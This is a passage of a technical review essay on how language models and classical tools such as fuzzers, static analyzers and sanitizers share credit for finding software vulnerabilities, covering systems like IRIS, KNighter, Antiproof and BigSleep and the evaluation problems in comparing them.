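Model-written seeds give a fuzzer an early lead that probably shrinks with time. On ARVO, fuzzers that had the model's seeds found almost nothing new after the first four to six hours. Fuzzers with only the usual seeds kept finding bugs throughout the 24 hours but were still behind at the end.

The remaining gap seems to consist mostly of bugs that the fuzzer can't easily find on its own. For bugs that the fuzzers triggered with either set of seeds, the model's seeds made AFL++ 1.46 times as fast and AFLRun 1.71 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. The model's seeds may save only some time when the fuzzer can find a bug without them.

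How long the lead lasts also depends on the format. Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025) tested ELFuzz, which uses a model to improve input generators over many rounds. Other seeds caught up with its coverage within 24 hours on libraries for JSON and regular expressions, which have fairly simple formats, but ELFuzz kept a large lead on the database SQLite, the logic solver cvc5 and the image library librsvg. On an audio decoder, G²FUZZ covered more code in 15 minutes than any other fuzzer did in 23 hours.

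Coverage can plateau even when the model writes more inputs. G²FUZZ calls the model again whenever fuzzing stalls, but between hours 24 and 48 it found only 32 new edges in imginfo and one in the audio program mp3gain.

A fair test would also give the fuzzer extra running time that costs as much as the model's seeds. SeedSmith's seeds cost $5.28 per bug on average, more than four times the cost of a 24-hour fuzzing run, though Zhu and colleagues call the expense negligible by comparison. Their runs used a single core, which costs $1.20 a day at a typical cloud price of five cents per core-hour. Four more days of fuzzing might find a few of the bugs that appear in one run out of ten, but would be less likely to find the ones that the model's files triggered immediately.

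The fuzzer-only baseline for AIxCC ran for only six hours per harness, so it may have stopped while seeds still made a large difference. But it used 16 cores, which gave it four times as much computing as one of Zhu and colleagues' 24-hour runs.

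## What does the model add when the classical part is a static analyzer?

A language model can help a static analyzer in two main ways. It can write rules that the analyzer lacks, so that the analyzer catches bugs it used to miss, or it can judge the analyzer's warnings and discard the false ones. Model-written rules have doubled the number of known Java bugs that one leading analyzer finds, and have led to dozens of confirmed new bugs in the Linux kernel. Models that judge warnings save people a lot of reading but also discard real bugs. Coding agents that read the code on their own now find more known bugs than older hybrids, which combine a model with an analyzer. The best hybrid of 2026 still beat an agent working alone, though in a test that favored the hybrid.

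### Writing rules and filtering warnings

Many security bugs occur when data from an untrusted source, such as a web request, reaches a sink without an adequate check on the way. CodeQL, an analyzer that turns a program into a database people can query, can trace data through hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but only between the sources and sinks on its lists. People write most of these lists by hand, and no list covers every library.

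In the first design, the model adds the missing sources and sinks or writes a new checker, which is a small program that looks for one pattern of bug. In the second, the model filters the analyzer's warnings, as Theori's models did in AIxCC. *QASecClaw* (2026) is a simple example that uses the analyzer Semgrep.

Recall is the share of the real bugs that a system reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs. Suppose a program has ten real bugs:

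| System | Warnings | Real bugs among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer alone | 50 | 4 | 40% | 8% |
| With a perfect filter | 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% |
| With an imperfect filter | 12 | 3 | 30% | 25% |
| With model-written rules added | 120 | 8 | 80% | 7% |
| With added rules and an imperfect filter | 28 | 7 | 70% | 25% |

A filter only removes warnings from the analyzer's output, so even a perfect filter can't find the six bugs the analyzer missed. New rules can find them but usually bring more false alarms, which is why many systems use both designs.

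An analyzer's recall can rise without the analyzer getting better at recognizing bugs. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) compared CodeQL releases from 2021 to 2026 on vulnerable C and C++ code and on fixed code. Recall rose from 7% to 21%, but the share of fixed code that CodeQL wrongly flagged rose by the same amount.

### IRIS and CodeQL's missing lists

An early system that used both designs was IRIS, by Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*. It works on Java projects in four steps:

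1. CodeQL lists the library functions that the project calls and the functions that it offers to other programs.
2. The model labels the sources and sinks for one type of bug.
3. CodeQL searches for paths between them, using the model's labels instead of its own lists.
4. The model reads the code along each path and rejects those that look harmless.

On 120 known vulnerabilities, CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. The researchers also tested the model's sources and sinks separately. The system found 36 with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks. The second result is lower than CodeQL alone, so new rules can lose bugs if they replace the old ones. The separate changes of +9 and −3 add up to +6, but together they gained 28 bugs, an interaction of +22. This synergy is strong because CodeQL needs to know both the source and the sink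 to find a path.

The filtering step improved precision with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 3 model. With smaller models it made the results worse.

These figures depend on the benchmark's labels. A bug counts as found if a reported path runs through code that developers later changed to fix it, even if the path has little to do with the flaw. Any other report counts as a false alarm, even if it points to a real bug that nobody has recorded. By this standard, on average 85% of IRIS's reports per project were false alarms. The researchers examined 50 alarms by hand and judged that 27 showed a possible way to attack the program. The bugs were also public, so GPT-4's training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

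Four previously unknown vulnerabilities in current Java projects are better evidence, because GPT-4 can't have read reports of them. The researchers confirmed that CodeQL alone missed all four, but did not test whether GPT-4 could have found them without CodeQL.

Later systems have the model write whole CodeQL queries. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that one of these, QLCoder, succeeded on 53% of the IRIS benchmark, compared with 46% for IRIS itself. But QLCoder starts from the published record of each vulnerability, as *ARQ* (2026) points out, so its score measures how well a model can turn a known bug into a query, which is easier than finding an unknown one. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) tested another query writer, MoCQ, with both CodeQL's and IRIS's lists of sources and sinks. MoCQ's queries did better than CodeQL's own with either list,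 so better queries and better lists seem to help in different ways.

### KNighter and the Linux kernel

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has much stronger evidence from new bugs. Its model reads a past fix to the Linux kernel, describes the mistake behind it, then plans and writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer. The system accepts a checker only if it gives fewer warnings on the fixed code than on the old code. This guards against the problem with CodeQL's newer releases, at least for the bug the checker came from.

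One fix concerned `devm_kzalloc`, a function that requests memory for a device driver and returns a null pointer if it fails. Developers had added missing null checks after calls to it at least six times, but no static analyzer checked for the pattern. The kernel uses the function more than 7,000 times, so having a model examine every use would be expensive. The model instead wrote one checker, which the analyzer could run on the whole kernel without further model fees. The checker found three new bugs.

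KNighter produced accepted checkers for 39 of 61 fixes, at about $0.24 per fix. Its checkers, including those from a second set of fixes, have found 92 previously unknown kernel bugs, which had existed for 4.3 years on average. Developers have confirmed 77 and fixed 57. These results don't depend on benchmark labels, and the model can't have memorized reports of these bugs because nobody had reported them.

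For an analyzer-only comparison, the researchers ran Smatch, which experts wrote for the kernel. It reported 4,840 errors and warnings but missed every real bug that KNighter had found. The researchers did not run a model alone, because of the cost.

As with model-written harnesses, removing either the model or the static analyzer from KNighter would lose every bug it found. The model mainly reduced the labor needed for work that an expert could have done. Writing the three example checkers for the model's prompts took the researchers about 40 hours.

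*TyPatch* (2026) describes a successor that limits the damage a model's mistakes can do. The model writes only short rules about the states an object can be in, and the same analysis code applies all of them.

### Real bugs that filters discard

KNighter also has a model judge its checkers' warnings. In a test on 79 warnings, this filter discarded 50 of the 72 false alarms and kept all seven real bugs. But with only seven real bugs in the test, a filter that discards a third of real bugs would still keep them all about 6% of the time.

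*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with worse results. It used 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers from two analyzers, and 40 of the warnings were real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters discarded 11 to 18 of the 40, depending on their design. Some of the 40 bugs may have been in the model's training data, but that would only have made the filters look better.

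An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed one of the real bugs. A driver rejects values above 16, then shortens the value from 64 to 32 bits and uses it to limit a loop that fills a 16-item array. Negative values pass the check, but the shortening turns some of them into positive numbers above 16.

In the researchers' own system, EVIDENT, the model writes a small program that sets up the relevant part of the driver, and the analyzer Frama-C decides whether the error can occur for any possible input. EVIDENT also checks that the model hasn't restricted the inputs or blocked the path to the suspicious line. With GPT-5.5, it discarded 102 of the 160 false alarms and no real bugs. It also discarded no real bugs with three other models.

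The filters that let GPT-5.5 decide still had slightly higher accuracy, because they discarded more false alarms. But accuracy is a poor measure for this job, because it gives the same weight to a hidden vulnerability as to a false alarm that someone has to read. EVIDENT's perfect record also calls for some caution, because its developers debugged the safeguards on the same 200 warnings, though with a different model.

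A filter should be judged by how many real bugs it discards as well as how many false positives it removes. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports a drop from 225 false positives to 20, which is impressive only if the filter discarded few real bugs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) adds that most evaluations measure only a pipeline's final result, so they don't show whether the model follows the analyzer even when the analyzer is wrong.

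A model can also correct the rule that caused a false alarm. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) takes this approach, which produces a revised query that people can inspect and reuse. A bad revision could still hide real bugs, but a reviewer would check one query instead of thousands of verdicts.

### Do newer models still need the analyzer?

IRIS gains little from a newer model. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran it with GPT-5.4 and compared it with two general coding agents that had neither special security tools nor internet search. The table totals the results for the four types of Java bug that IRIS covers, 105 known bugs in all.

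| System | Warnings | Known bugs found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 211 | 17 | 16% | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 801 | 43 | 41% | 5% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 443 | 33 | 31% | 7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, no analyzer | 117 | 60 | 57% | 51% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, no analyzer | 275 | 82 | 78% | 30% |

With the newer model, GPT-5.4, IRIS was more selective but found fewer bugs. Codex found almost twice as many with the same model, so IRIS's fixed sequence of steps seems to limit what the model can find. Memorization could explain some of the agents' success, since the bugs were public before the models' training data ended. It is less likely to explain the gap between Codex and IRIS, because both used the same model.

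KNighter did even worse in this study, finding none of 110 known C and C++ bugs, while Codex found 66 and CodeQL found 15. The test did not suit KNighter because its checkers came from 18 kernel fixes and look only for similar mistakes. A tool like this can do badly on a benchmark of assorted bugs and still find many new bugs of the kinds its checkers target.

An analyzer's rules can also help an agent that doesn't run the analyzer. When the researchers supplied a perfect list of the functions that allocate and free memory in each project, the number of memory leaks found, out of 50, rose from three to 28 for CodeQL, from 34 to 45 for Codex, and from 40 to 48 for Claude Code. Even with the list, CodeQL found fewer leaks than either agent had found without it. The bugs the agents missed tended to be in larger files, whereas file size made little difference to IRIS, so an analyzer may still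 help by pointing agents to the right place in a large codebase.

In *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026), models write detectors that flag any dangerous call an attacker might be able to reach, without checking in detail how the data gets there. An agent then examines each flagged call and tries to demonstrate an attack on a running copy of the program. For a bug that exposes files, for example, the system hides a random secret in a file and accepts the attack only if the agent can produce the secret.

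The researchers tested Antiproof on 46 bugs from BountyBench, a public benchmark, and 20 from KEVBench, their own collection of bugs that attackers are known to have exploited. The KEVBench bugs became public in 2025 and 2026.

| System | BountyBench (46) | KEVBench (20) | Total (66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Semgrep alone | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6, no analyzer | 31 | 8 | 39 |
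| Codex with GPT-5.5, no analyzer | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Antiproof with Opus 4.6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Antiproof with GPT-5.5 | 44 | 20 | 64 |

Adding the detectors to the same models raised the totals by 22 and 27 bugs. Some of this gain probably comes from how the researchers built the detectors. They studied more than 400 vulnerability reports from the projects in the evaluation, and Antiproof refines each detector until it misses no bugs in its dataset. If that dataset included the benchmark's bugs, the detectors had a large advantage over the agents, which had 30 minutes per target.

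The agents working alone found a smaller share of the bugs in KEVBench than in BountyBench. Claude Code's share fell from 67% to 40%. The models may have remembered some of the older BountyBench bugs from training, but the newer KEVBench bugs may also be harder.

Antiproof's detectors find so many bugs partly because they flag so many suspects. When the researchers replaced the loose search with ordinary data-flow analysis, the detectors flagged 46 of the 66 bugs instead of 64, but the number of suspects fell from 32,705 to 2,028. The loose search is practical only because agents can test its suspects, which are too many for a person to check.

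Another ablation suggests that newer models need less help from the analyzer. Antiproof normally gives the agent facts about the code around each suspect. Without them, the total fell from 62 to 51 with GPT-5.3-Codex but only from 64 to 60 with GPT-5.5. The agents still had the list of suspects, so this doesn't show how well they would do without the detectors.

Antiproof also scanned 50 widely used projects for new bugs, at a cost of $2,828. It flagged 17,574 suspects and demonstrated attacks for 510. The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and 12 have so far received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly recorded vulnerabilities. The other demonstrations passed an automatic test, but maintainers may not accept all of them as security problems. The researchers did not run an agent alone on the same 50 projects, so we can't tell how many of these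 finds needed the detectors.

Cost may be a more lasting reason to keep the analyzer. Shakevsky and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that it spent $20,000 running its model Claude Mythos about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD. Antiproof checked its 4,118 suspects in OpenBSD for $612 and rediscovered the best-known bug from that campaign. However, the comparison is biased in Antiproof's favor because Anthropic had already published the bug.

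## What does the model find when the fuzzer is taken away?

Without a fuzzer, language models still find serious vulnerabilities, even in programs that fuzzers have tested for years. In Chrome's JavaScript engine, Google's model-based system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities in six months and a specialized fuzzer found 37, and the two sets only partly overlapped. But these systems still use most of the other classical tools. They compile and run the program, and a crash or a sanitizer report usually confirms the bug. When a bug causes no crash, something else has to establish which rule the program broke, and there is less evidence about how well models do this.

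### How an agent works without a fuzzer

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a very simple setup for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The agent gets a container with the program and its source code, cut off from the internet. The prompt amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability. A typical attempt then goes like this:

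1. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about a flaw.
2. It runs the program to confirm or reject the hypothesis.
3. If the result is unclear, it adds debugging code or uses a debugger, then revises the hypothesis and tries again.
4. It finishes with a bug report or the conclusion that it found no bug.

Fuzzing Brain used a similar strategy in AIxCC, but its developers fixed the steps and the number of attempts in advance, whereas here the agent decides what to try next. The agent also needs far fewer runs than a fuzzer because each run tests a particular idea.

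"Model alone" could therefore describe several different experiments:

| Setting | What the agent can use | What can confirm a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | The source code | The model's own judgment |
| Reading and running | Also a compiler, the program and a debugger | Visible misbehavior, such as a crash |
| Running with a sanitizer | Also sanitizer checks | Also memory errors that would otherwise be silent |
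| Free choice of tools | Also a fuzzer | The same as in the row above |

An agent in the second or third setting can end up in the fourth by writing a short script that feeds the program random inputs. To know what a model finds without fuzzing, one has to check both the commands it ran and the tools the researchers installed.

Newer models are also better at writing such scripts. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu had agents write software for the compression format Zstd and asked some of them to test it by fuzzing. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol mostly produced worthless random inputs that ran the same code repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra fuzzed in a more structured way and found non-trivial bugs. The bugs were in code the agents had just written, so the result may not carry over to mature software. Still, uninstalling the fuzzer probably restricts current agents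 less than older ones.

### BigSleep and Fuzzilli on the same code

The best comparison of a model and a fuzzer in everyday use comes from Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared BigSleep with the fuzzer Fuzzilli on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli generates JavaScript programs and runs them in the engine. Groß, Koch and colleagues built it to find flaws in just-in-time compilers, which translate JavaScript into machine code while a program runs (*FUZZILLI*, 2023). It is much harder for a model to outperform than a general-purpose fuzzer like the one in the AIxCC baseline.

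Both systems look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, and the first of them usually pick up a change within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Using new code avoids a weakness of many benchmarks, whose bugs may already be described in the model's training data.

The comparison covers April to September 2026. Which system comes out ahead depends on what one counts:

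| What is counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's lead in the first row includes many configuration and integration problems, which were real but had little effect on security. Fuzzilli's lead in the second row includes many duplicates. In one case, an automatic system filed a Fuzzilli crash and closed it later the same day, when the crash stopped occurring. The developers had probably just fixed the same bug in response to another report with a slightly different stack trace.

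Groß therefore counted only "actionable" vulnerabilities, meaning those that were mentioned in at least one fix and that developers had not marked as duplicates or intended behavior. About 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 47% of BigSleep's were actionable. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because a duplicate is usually a real crash.

Groß calls the final result roughly a tie. If each of the 82 finds had been equally likely to come from either system, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 37 would happen about 44% of the time.

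The overlap matters more for attribution. It was 25% in the bug tracker, but Groß notes that this method tends to underestimate overlap, presumably because developers fix a bug soon after one system reports it, before the other has had much chance to find it. Like final-step attribution, this method favors whichever system was first.

Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that both systems could in principle find roughly 60% of them. This figure is more useful, but it may overstate the model's ability, because the training data could include reports or fixes for the older bugs.

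If BigSleep found 45 bugs and Fuzzilli found 37, and the percentages are shares of all the distinct bugs, a 25% overlap would mean that both systems found about 16 bugs, BigSleep alone 29 and Fuzzilli alone 21. With a 60% overlap, those figures would be about 31, 14 and six. The 60% comes from a different collection of bugs, so these numbers only give a rough sense of scale. Either way, switching off one system would lose bugs, and Groß recommends using both.

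In an earlier conference talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith said that concurrency bugs remained hard to find by fuzzing. These bugs depend on the order in which parallel parts of a program run, so even the right input may not cause a crash. A model can notice a missing lock by reading the code, but it may also have trouble producing a crash.

Fuzzers probably have the advantage when a bug needs a strange combination of features that nobody would think to test. For example, in *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026), the author asked a model to study past bugs in the compiler for the Gleam programming language and think of more edge cases. The model found one bug for $20, and the author then turned to a fuzzer that generates whole Gleam programs. This was one person's informal attempt, so it is weak evidence of what a carefully designed agent could do.

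The V8 comparison doesn't show which approach is better value. Groß gives no cost per bug, because Google has not tuned either system for cost and has put less work into making BigSleep efficient.

It also doesn't test a model without classical tools to confirm its findings. Both systems report through ClusterFuzz, Google's service for running fuzzers and sorting crashes. BigSleep's 45 vulnerabilities are evidence of what a model finds without a fuzzer but with much the same crash checking a fuzzer gets.

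### Bugs that years of fuzzing had missed

In 2024, Google's BigSleep found a memory error in the database SQLite, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. Google's researchers tried to find the bug again with traditional fuzzing and could not.

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source software. The agent worked in a virtual machine with debuggers and fuzzers but no instructions for using them. The researchers describe three of the bugs in detail, and for two of them the agent first tried fuzzing, which failed.

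One bug was in Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files. After fuzzing and a first reading of the code found nothing significant, the agent read the project's change history. It found an old security fix, looked for other places that called the same function, and found one that still had the problem. It then wrote a file that crashed the program.

The second was in OpenSC, a tool for smart cards. Fuzzing failed again, so the agent searched for functions that programmers often misuse. It found a line that joined several strings without checking that the result would fit in the buffer. Existing fuzzers had rarely run this line because an input has to meet many conditions to reach it.

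The third bug, an overflow in the GIF library CGIF, is the clearest example of what a model can add. The library relied on compressed data never being larger than the original, which is almost always true. The agent identified that the compression method, LZW, can produce larger output when its table of symbols fills up, and it wrote a test that proved this. A fuzzer could run every line and take every branch without triggering the overflow, because it needs a very specific sequence of operations. Coverage feedback would be little help in finding that sequence.

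The agent's failure to find these bugs by fuzzing is weak evidence that fuzzers can't find them, because the agent may have fuzzed badly or stopped early, as GPT-5.6 Sol's efforts suggest. The long record of fuzzing by others is better evidence, since some of the projects in the study had received millions of hours of it.

However, a better harness can let a fuzzer find a bug that fuzzing has missed for years. The 25-year-old OpenSSL bug mentioned earlier turned up within a minute once QuartetFuzz had repaired a harness. Ordinary fuzzing with a better harness might also have found some of the 500 vulnerabilities, though this is less likely for the CGIF bug than for the others. The researchers also picked these three cases to show the advantages of language models, so the rest may be less striking.

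Later results involve harder targets but give even less basis for comparing models with fuzzers. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found critical vulnerabilities in widely used browsers and operating systems, including Chrome, Safari and Linux. Techdirt's *bug hunting* page carries a ProPublica report that Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April 2026 alone. These results leave little doubt that the models are useful, but finding out how many of the bugs needed a model would require running a good fuzzer on the same code, as Groß did for V8.

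### Bugs that cause no crash

A logic bug makes a program break an unwritten rule about how it should behave. The program keeps running, so a fuzzer can trigger the bug without detecting it.

matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, discusses a simple example in a library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or else a single b". In the text "zabb", the first match should be the whole text, but an older version of the library returned only "b". A programmer had complained that a generic fuzzer couldn't find this bug, for lack of an oracle that knew the right answer.

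matklad then wrote a fuzzer that did have such an oracle. It found the bug, along with another one in the same version. A common way to build an oracle of this kind is to write a second program that does the same job slowly but simply, and compare the two answers. The test was easier than a real search because matklad knew in advance what to look for, as the post openly says. But it shows that a fuzzer can find logic bugs if someone supplies the rule.

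For larger programs, writing down the rule is often the hard part. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) presents a case study of oracles for failures of site isolation, the browser feature that keeps websites apart. Such work may become more important as programmers move to languages like Rust, which prevent most memory errors but not logic errors.

#### Letting the model write the rule

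A model can write the rules a program should follow, while a classical tool searches for inputs that break them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation and infers properties that should always hold, for example that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. The agent turns each property into a test, and the Hypothesis library generates inputs to try to make the test fail.

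Anthropic's summary of this work reports hundreds of potential bugs in popular Python projects such as NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. The researchers carefully reviewed each one before reporting it. This review was important because a failed test can mean that the model got the property wrong, just as a crash can come from a faulty harness.

This agent uses something much like a fuzzer, so the model is not working alone. In most hybrid systems, the model helps reach the faulty code and a sanitizer decides whether there is a bug, but here the model defines what counts as a bug and a classical tool finds the input that triggers it.

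b-erdem (2026), in *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, describes the same division of labor for distributed systems, in which several computers have to agree on shared data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the code of etcd, a widely used data store, and wrote a rule in the specification language TLA+. A search for violations then produced a sequence of events that broke the rule. It matched an open etcd bug that someone had reported after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have remembered the report. It is only one bug, a person had already found it, and the account comes from the developer of the tool.

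Mathematical proof takes this approach further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from their compiled code, and found bugs along the way that nobody had noticed for years. A proof attempt can expose a bug because a false property has no valid proof, and the step where the attempt fails may point to the mistake. The proof checker replaces the sanitizer, but it checks only whether the proof is valid, not whether the model chose the right property to prove.

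*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay from the Imperial College London project of the same name, proposes a way to check models that audit code that takes fewer resources. The model writes down its assumptions about the program, and a fuzzer then tries to break them. A broken assumption gives the model something concrete to investigate, though one that survives may still be false.

#### Simple methods against elaborate ones

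Such arrangements do not always beat simpler ones. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. The study covers both historical and previously unknown bugs. The results are important evidence for attribution because crashes and sanitizers help a model least with logic bugs.

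One plausible explanation is that every added step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If it has to write a formal rule before it can search, a slightly wrong rule can make the search miss the bug or produce many false reports. An agent with fewer fixed steps can revise its approach as it reads.

Tests of agents that write software suggest something similar. Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* compared 26 instructions, such as to use fuzzing, property-based testing or a particular proof tool. With GPT-5.6 Sol, giving no instruction about testing was among the best choices because the agents used most of the techniques badly.

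The pattern may not last. When Luu repeated the work with GPT-6 Astra on a harder task, many of the techniques did better than no instruction, though Luu ran each only 25 times and warns against reading much into the differences. Still, a method too complicated for one model may suit its successor, so the ranking of the four methods for logic bugs could change too.

### What running the program adds

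*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), a maintainer's account of Anthropic's OSS Scanner, shows how much the tools around a model can matter. The scanner, announced in October 2026, looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects and reports them privately to the maintainers. The account covers radare2, which has more than a million lines of code and is used to analyze compiled programs. About two weeks after signing up, pancake received 372 reports, with AddressSanitizer logs and inputs that reproduced the bugs, and noticed no false positives among them.

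Bugs in radare2 were already hard to find. The project had gone through years of static analysis and fuzzing with AddressSanitizer, and earlier in 2026 its maintainer, pancake, had fixed all the bugs reported by OpenAI's Daybreak. But pancake gives much of the credit for the scanner's findings to its private tooling, which builds radare2 with the sanitizer, runs it, prepares inputs that reproduce the bugs and verifies the findings.

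Many of the reports described flaws other than memory errors, including sandbox escapes, command injection and authentication bypasses, which AddressSanitizer doesn't detect. A reproducing input can still demonstrate such a bug, for example by making the program run a command it should have refused, but the model or its developers must decide what behavior would prove the flaw.

The lack of false positives applies only to the scanner's output after this checking, not to the model's first guesses. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many suspected bugs the scanner discarded for radare2. According to ZenML's *AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery and Patching at Scale*, an Anthropic scan of more than 1,000 projects produced 23,000 candidates, of which Anthropic had reported 1,600 (7%) to maintainers. The rest weren't necessarily false, since many may have been waiting for someone to check them.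 ZenML concludes that verification, sorting and patching have become the bottleneck.

Agents that report warnings without having to prove them score much worse. In the test on known Java bugs described earlier, about half of Codex's warnings and most of Claude Code's matched no recorded bug. Running the program may not explain the whole difference from the radare2 results, because the models and projects also differed, and the Java test counted any unrecorded bug as a false alarm.

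A comparison in *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, by the database company Materialize, comes closer to isolating the effect of checking. In limited tests, Claude Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6, but it reported fewer false positives because it looked at more of the surrounding code to make sure that a bug could be triggered. This extra checking used many more tokens.

A model that makes the final decision in place of a classical tool can also reject real bugs, as GPT-5.5 did in the filters for Android driver warnings. Removing the oracle can therefore increase missed bugs as well as false reports, and a study that counts only false reports would understate the errors.

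Leano (2026) says in *Xint's False Positive Rate*, a post from Theori's product team, that the false positive rate of the latest models in application security is unknown. Theori sells a competing product, so it has an interest in raising this doubt, but the published figures do little to settle it.

#### An experiment that would separate reading from running

Most bug-finding benchmarks count only inputs that cause a crash, so they can't measure how many bugs an agent identifies without running the program. *FuzzingBrain V2* tested its system without the component that runs the agent's PoVs. The agent may still have correctly identified some of the bugs that the system lost, but the test didn't count them.

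A better experiment would run the same agent on the same known bugs in each of the four settings in the table above. In every setting, the agent would name the faulty code and explain the flaw. Reviewers would compare its answers with the developers' fixes without knowing which setting each answer came from. Researchers would also have to investigate reports that matched no known bug, since some could be real bugs that nobody had recorded.

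Suppose the agent correctly identifies 30 bugs and makes 10 false reports when it can run the program. If it identifies the same 30 by reading the code alone but makes 60 false reports, then running the program mainly filters out false reports. If it identifies only 15, then what it learned from running the program helped it find the other 15.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. FuzzingBrain V2 missed most of the hardest bugs it had previously found when its agent lost the tools that showed which functions an input had reached. The experiment counted crashes, so the tools may have helped the agent trigger bugs it had already spotted. But for an attacker or a maintainer with limited time, a suspicion that nobody can confirm is much less useful than a working test.

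### Does the confirmation deserve part of the credit?

The argument for independent discovery is strongest where the model and the fuzzer had the same oracle. Fuzzers had used AddressSanitizer on radare2 for years, and both BigSleep and Fuzzilli pass their crashes to ClusterFuzz. The oracle was necessary to confirm many of these bugs, but it can't explain why the model found some that the fuzzer missed, so the difference must come from how each system chose what to test, or from luck and running time. In the CGIF case, the model derived the test from how a compression method works, and running the test only confirmed the bug.

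The opposing argument is that the models do best where classical tools give them quick and reliable answers. In February, Carlini and colleagues looked for memory corruption because crashes and sanitizers make it fairly easy to confirm. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek suggests that finding vulnerabilities may suit language models better than any other software engineering problem. His reasons include closed loops and tools that respond to each attempt. On this view, a sanitizer helps guide the search as well as confirm the final answer, because an agent that tries 100 inputs needs to know how the first 99 failed.

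Both arguments can be right about the same bug. A model can have an idea that no fuzzer would have tested and still need to run the program to confirm the vulnerability. The main disagreement is over how much the agent would still find if it could only read the code. The large counts of confirmed bugs don't resolve this, because they leave out any bug the agent found by reading but couldn't confirm.

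Logic bugs offer the best chance of an answer because sanitizers rarely help with them. If models keep finding these bugs with simple methods, and maintainers keep accepting the reports, crash detection will become a less likely explanation for the models' success. Each finding would still need a check that the behavior is wrong. A second program can do this automatically for the regular expression bug, but a sandbox or a login system may need a maintainer who knows what the code was supposed to do.
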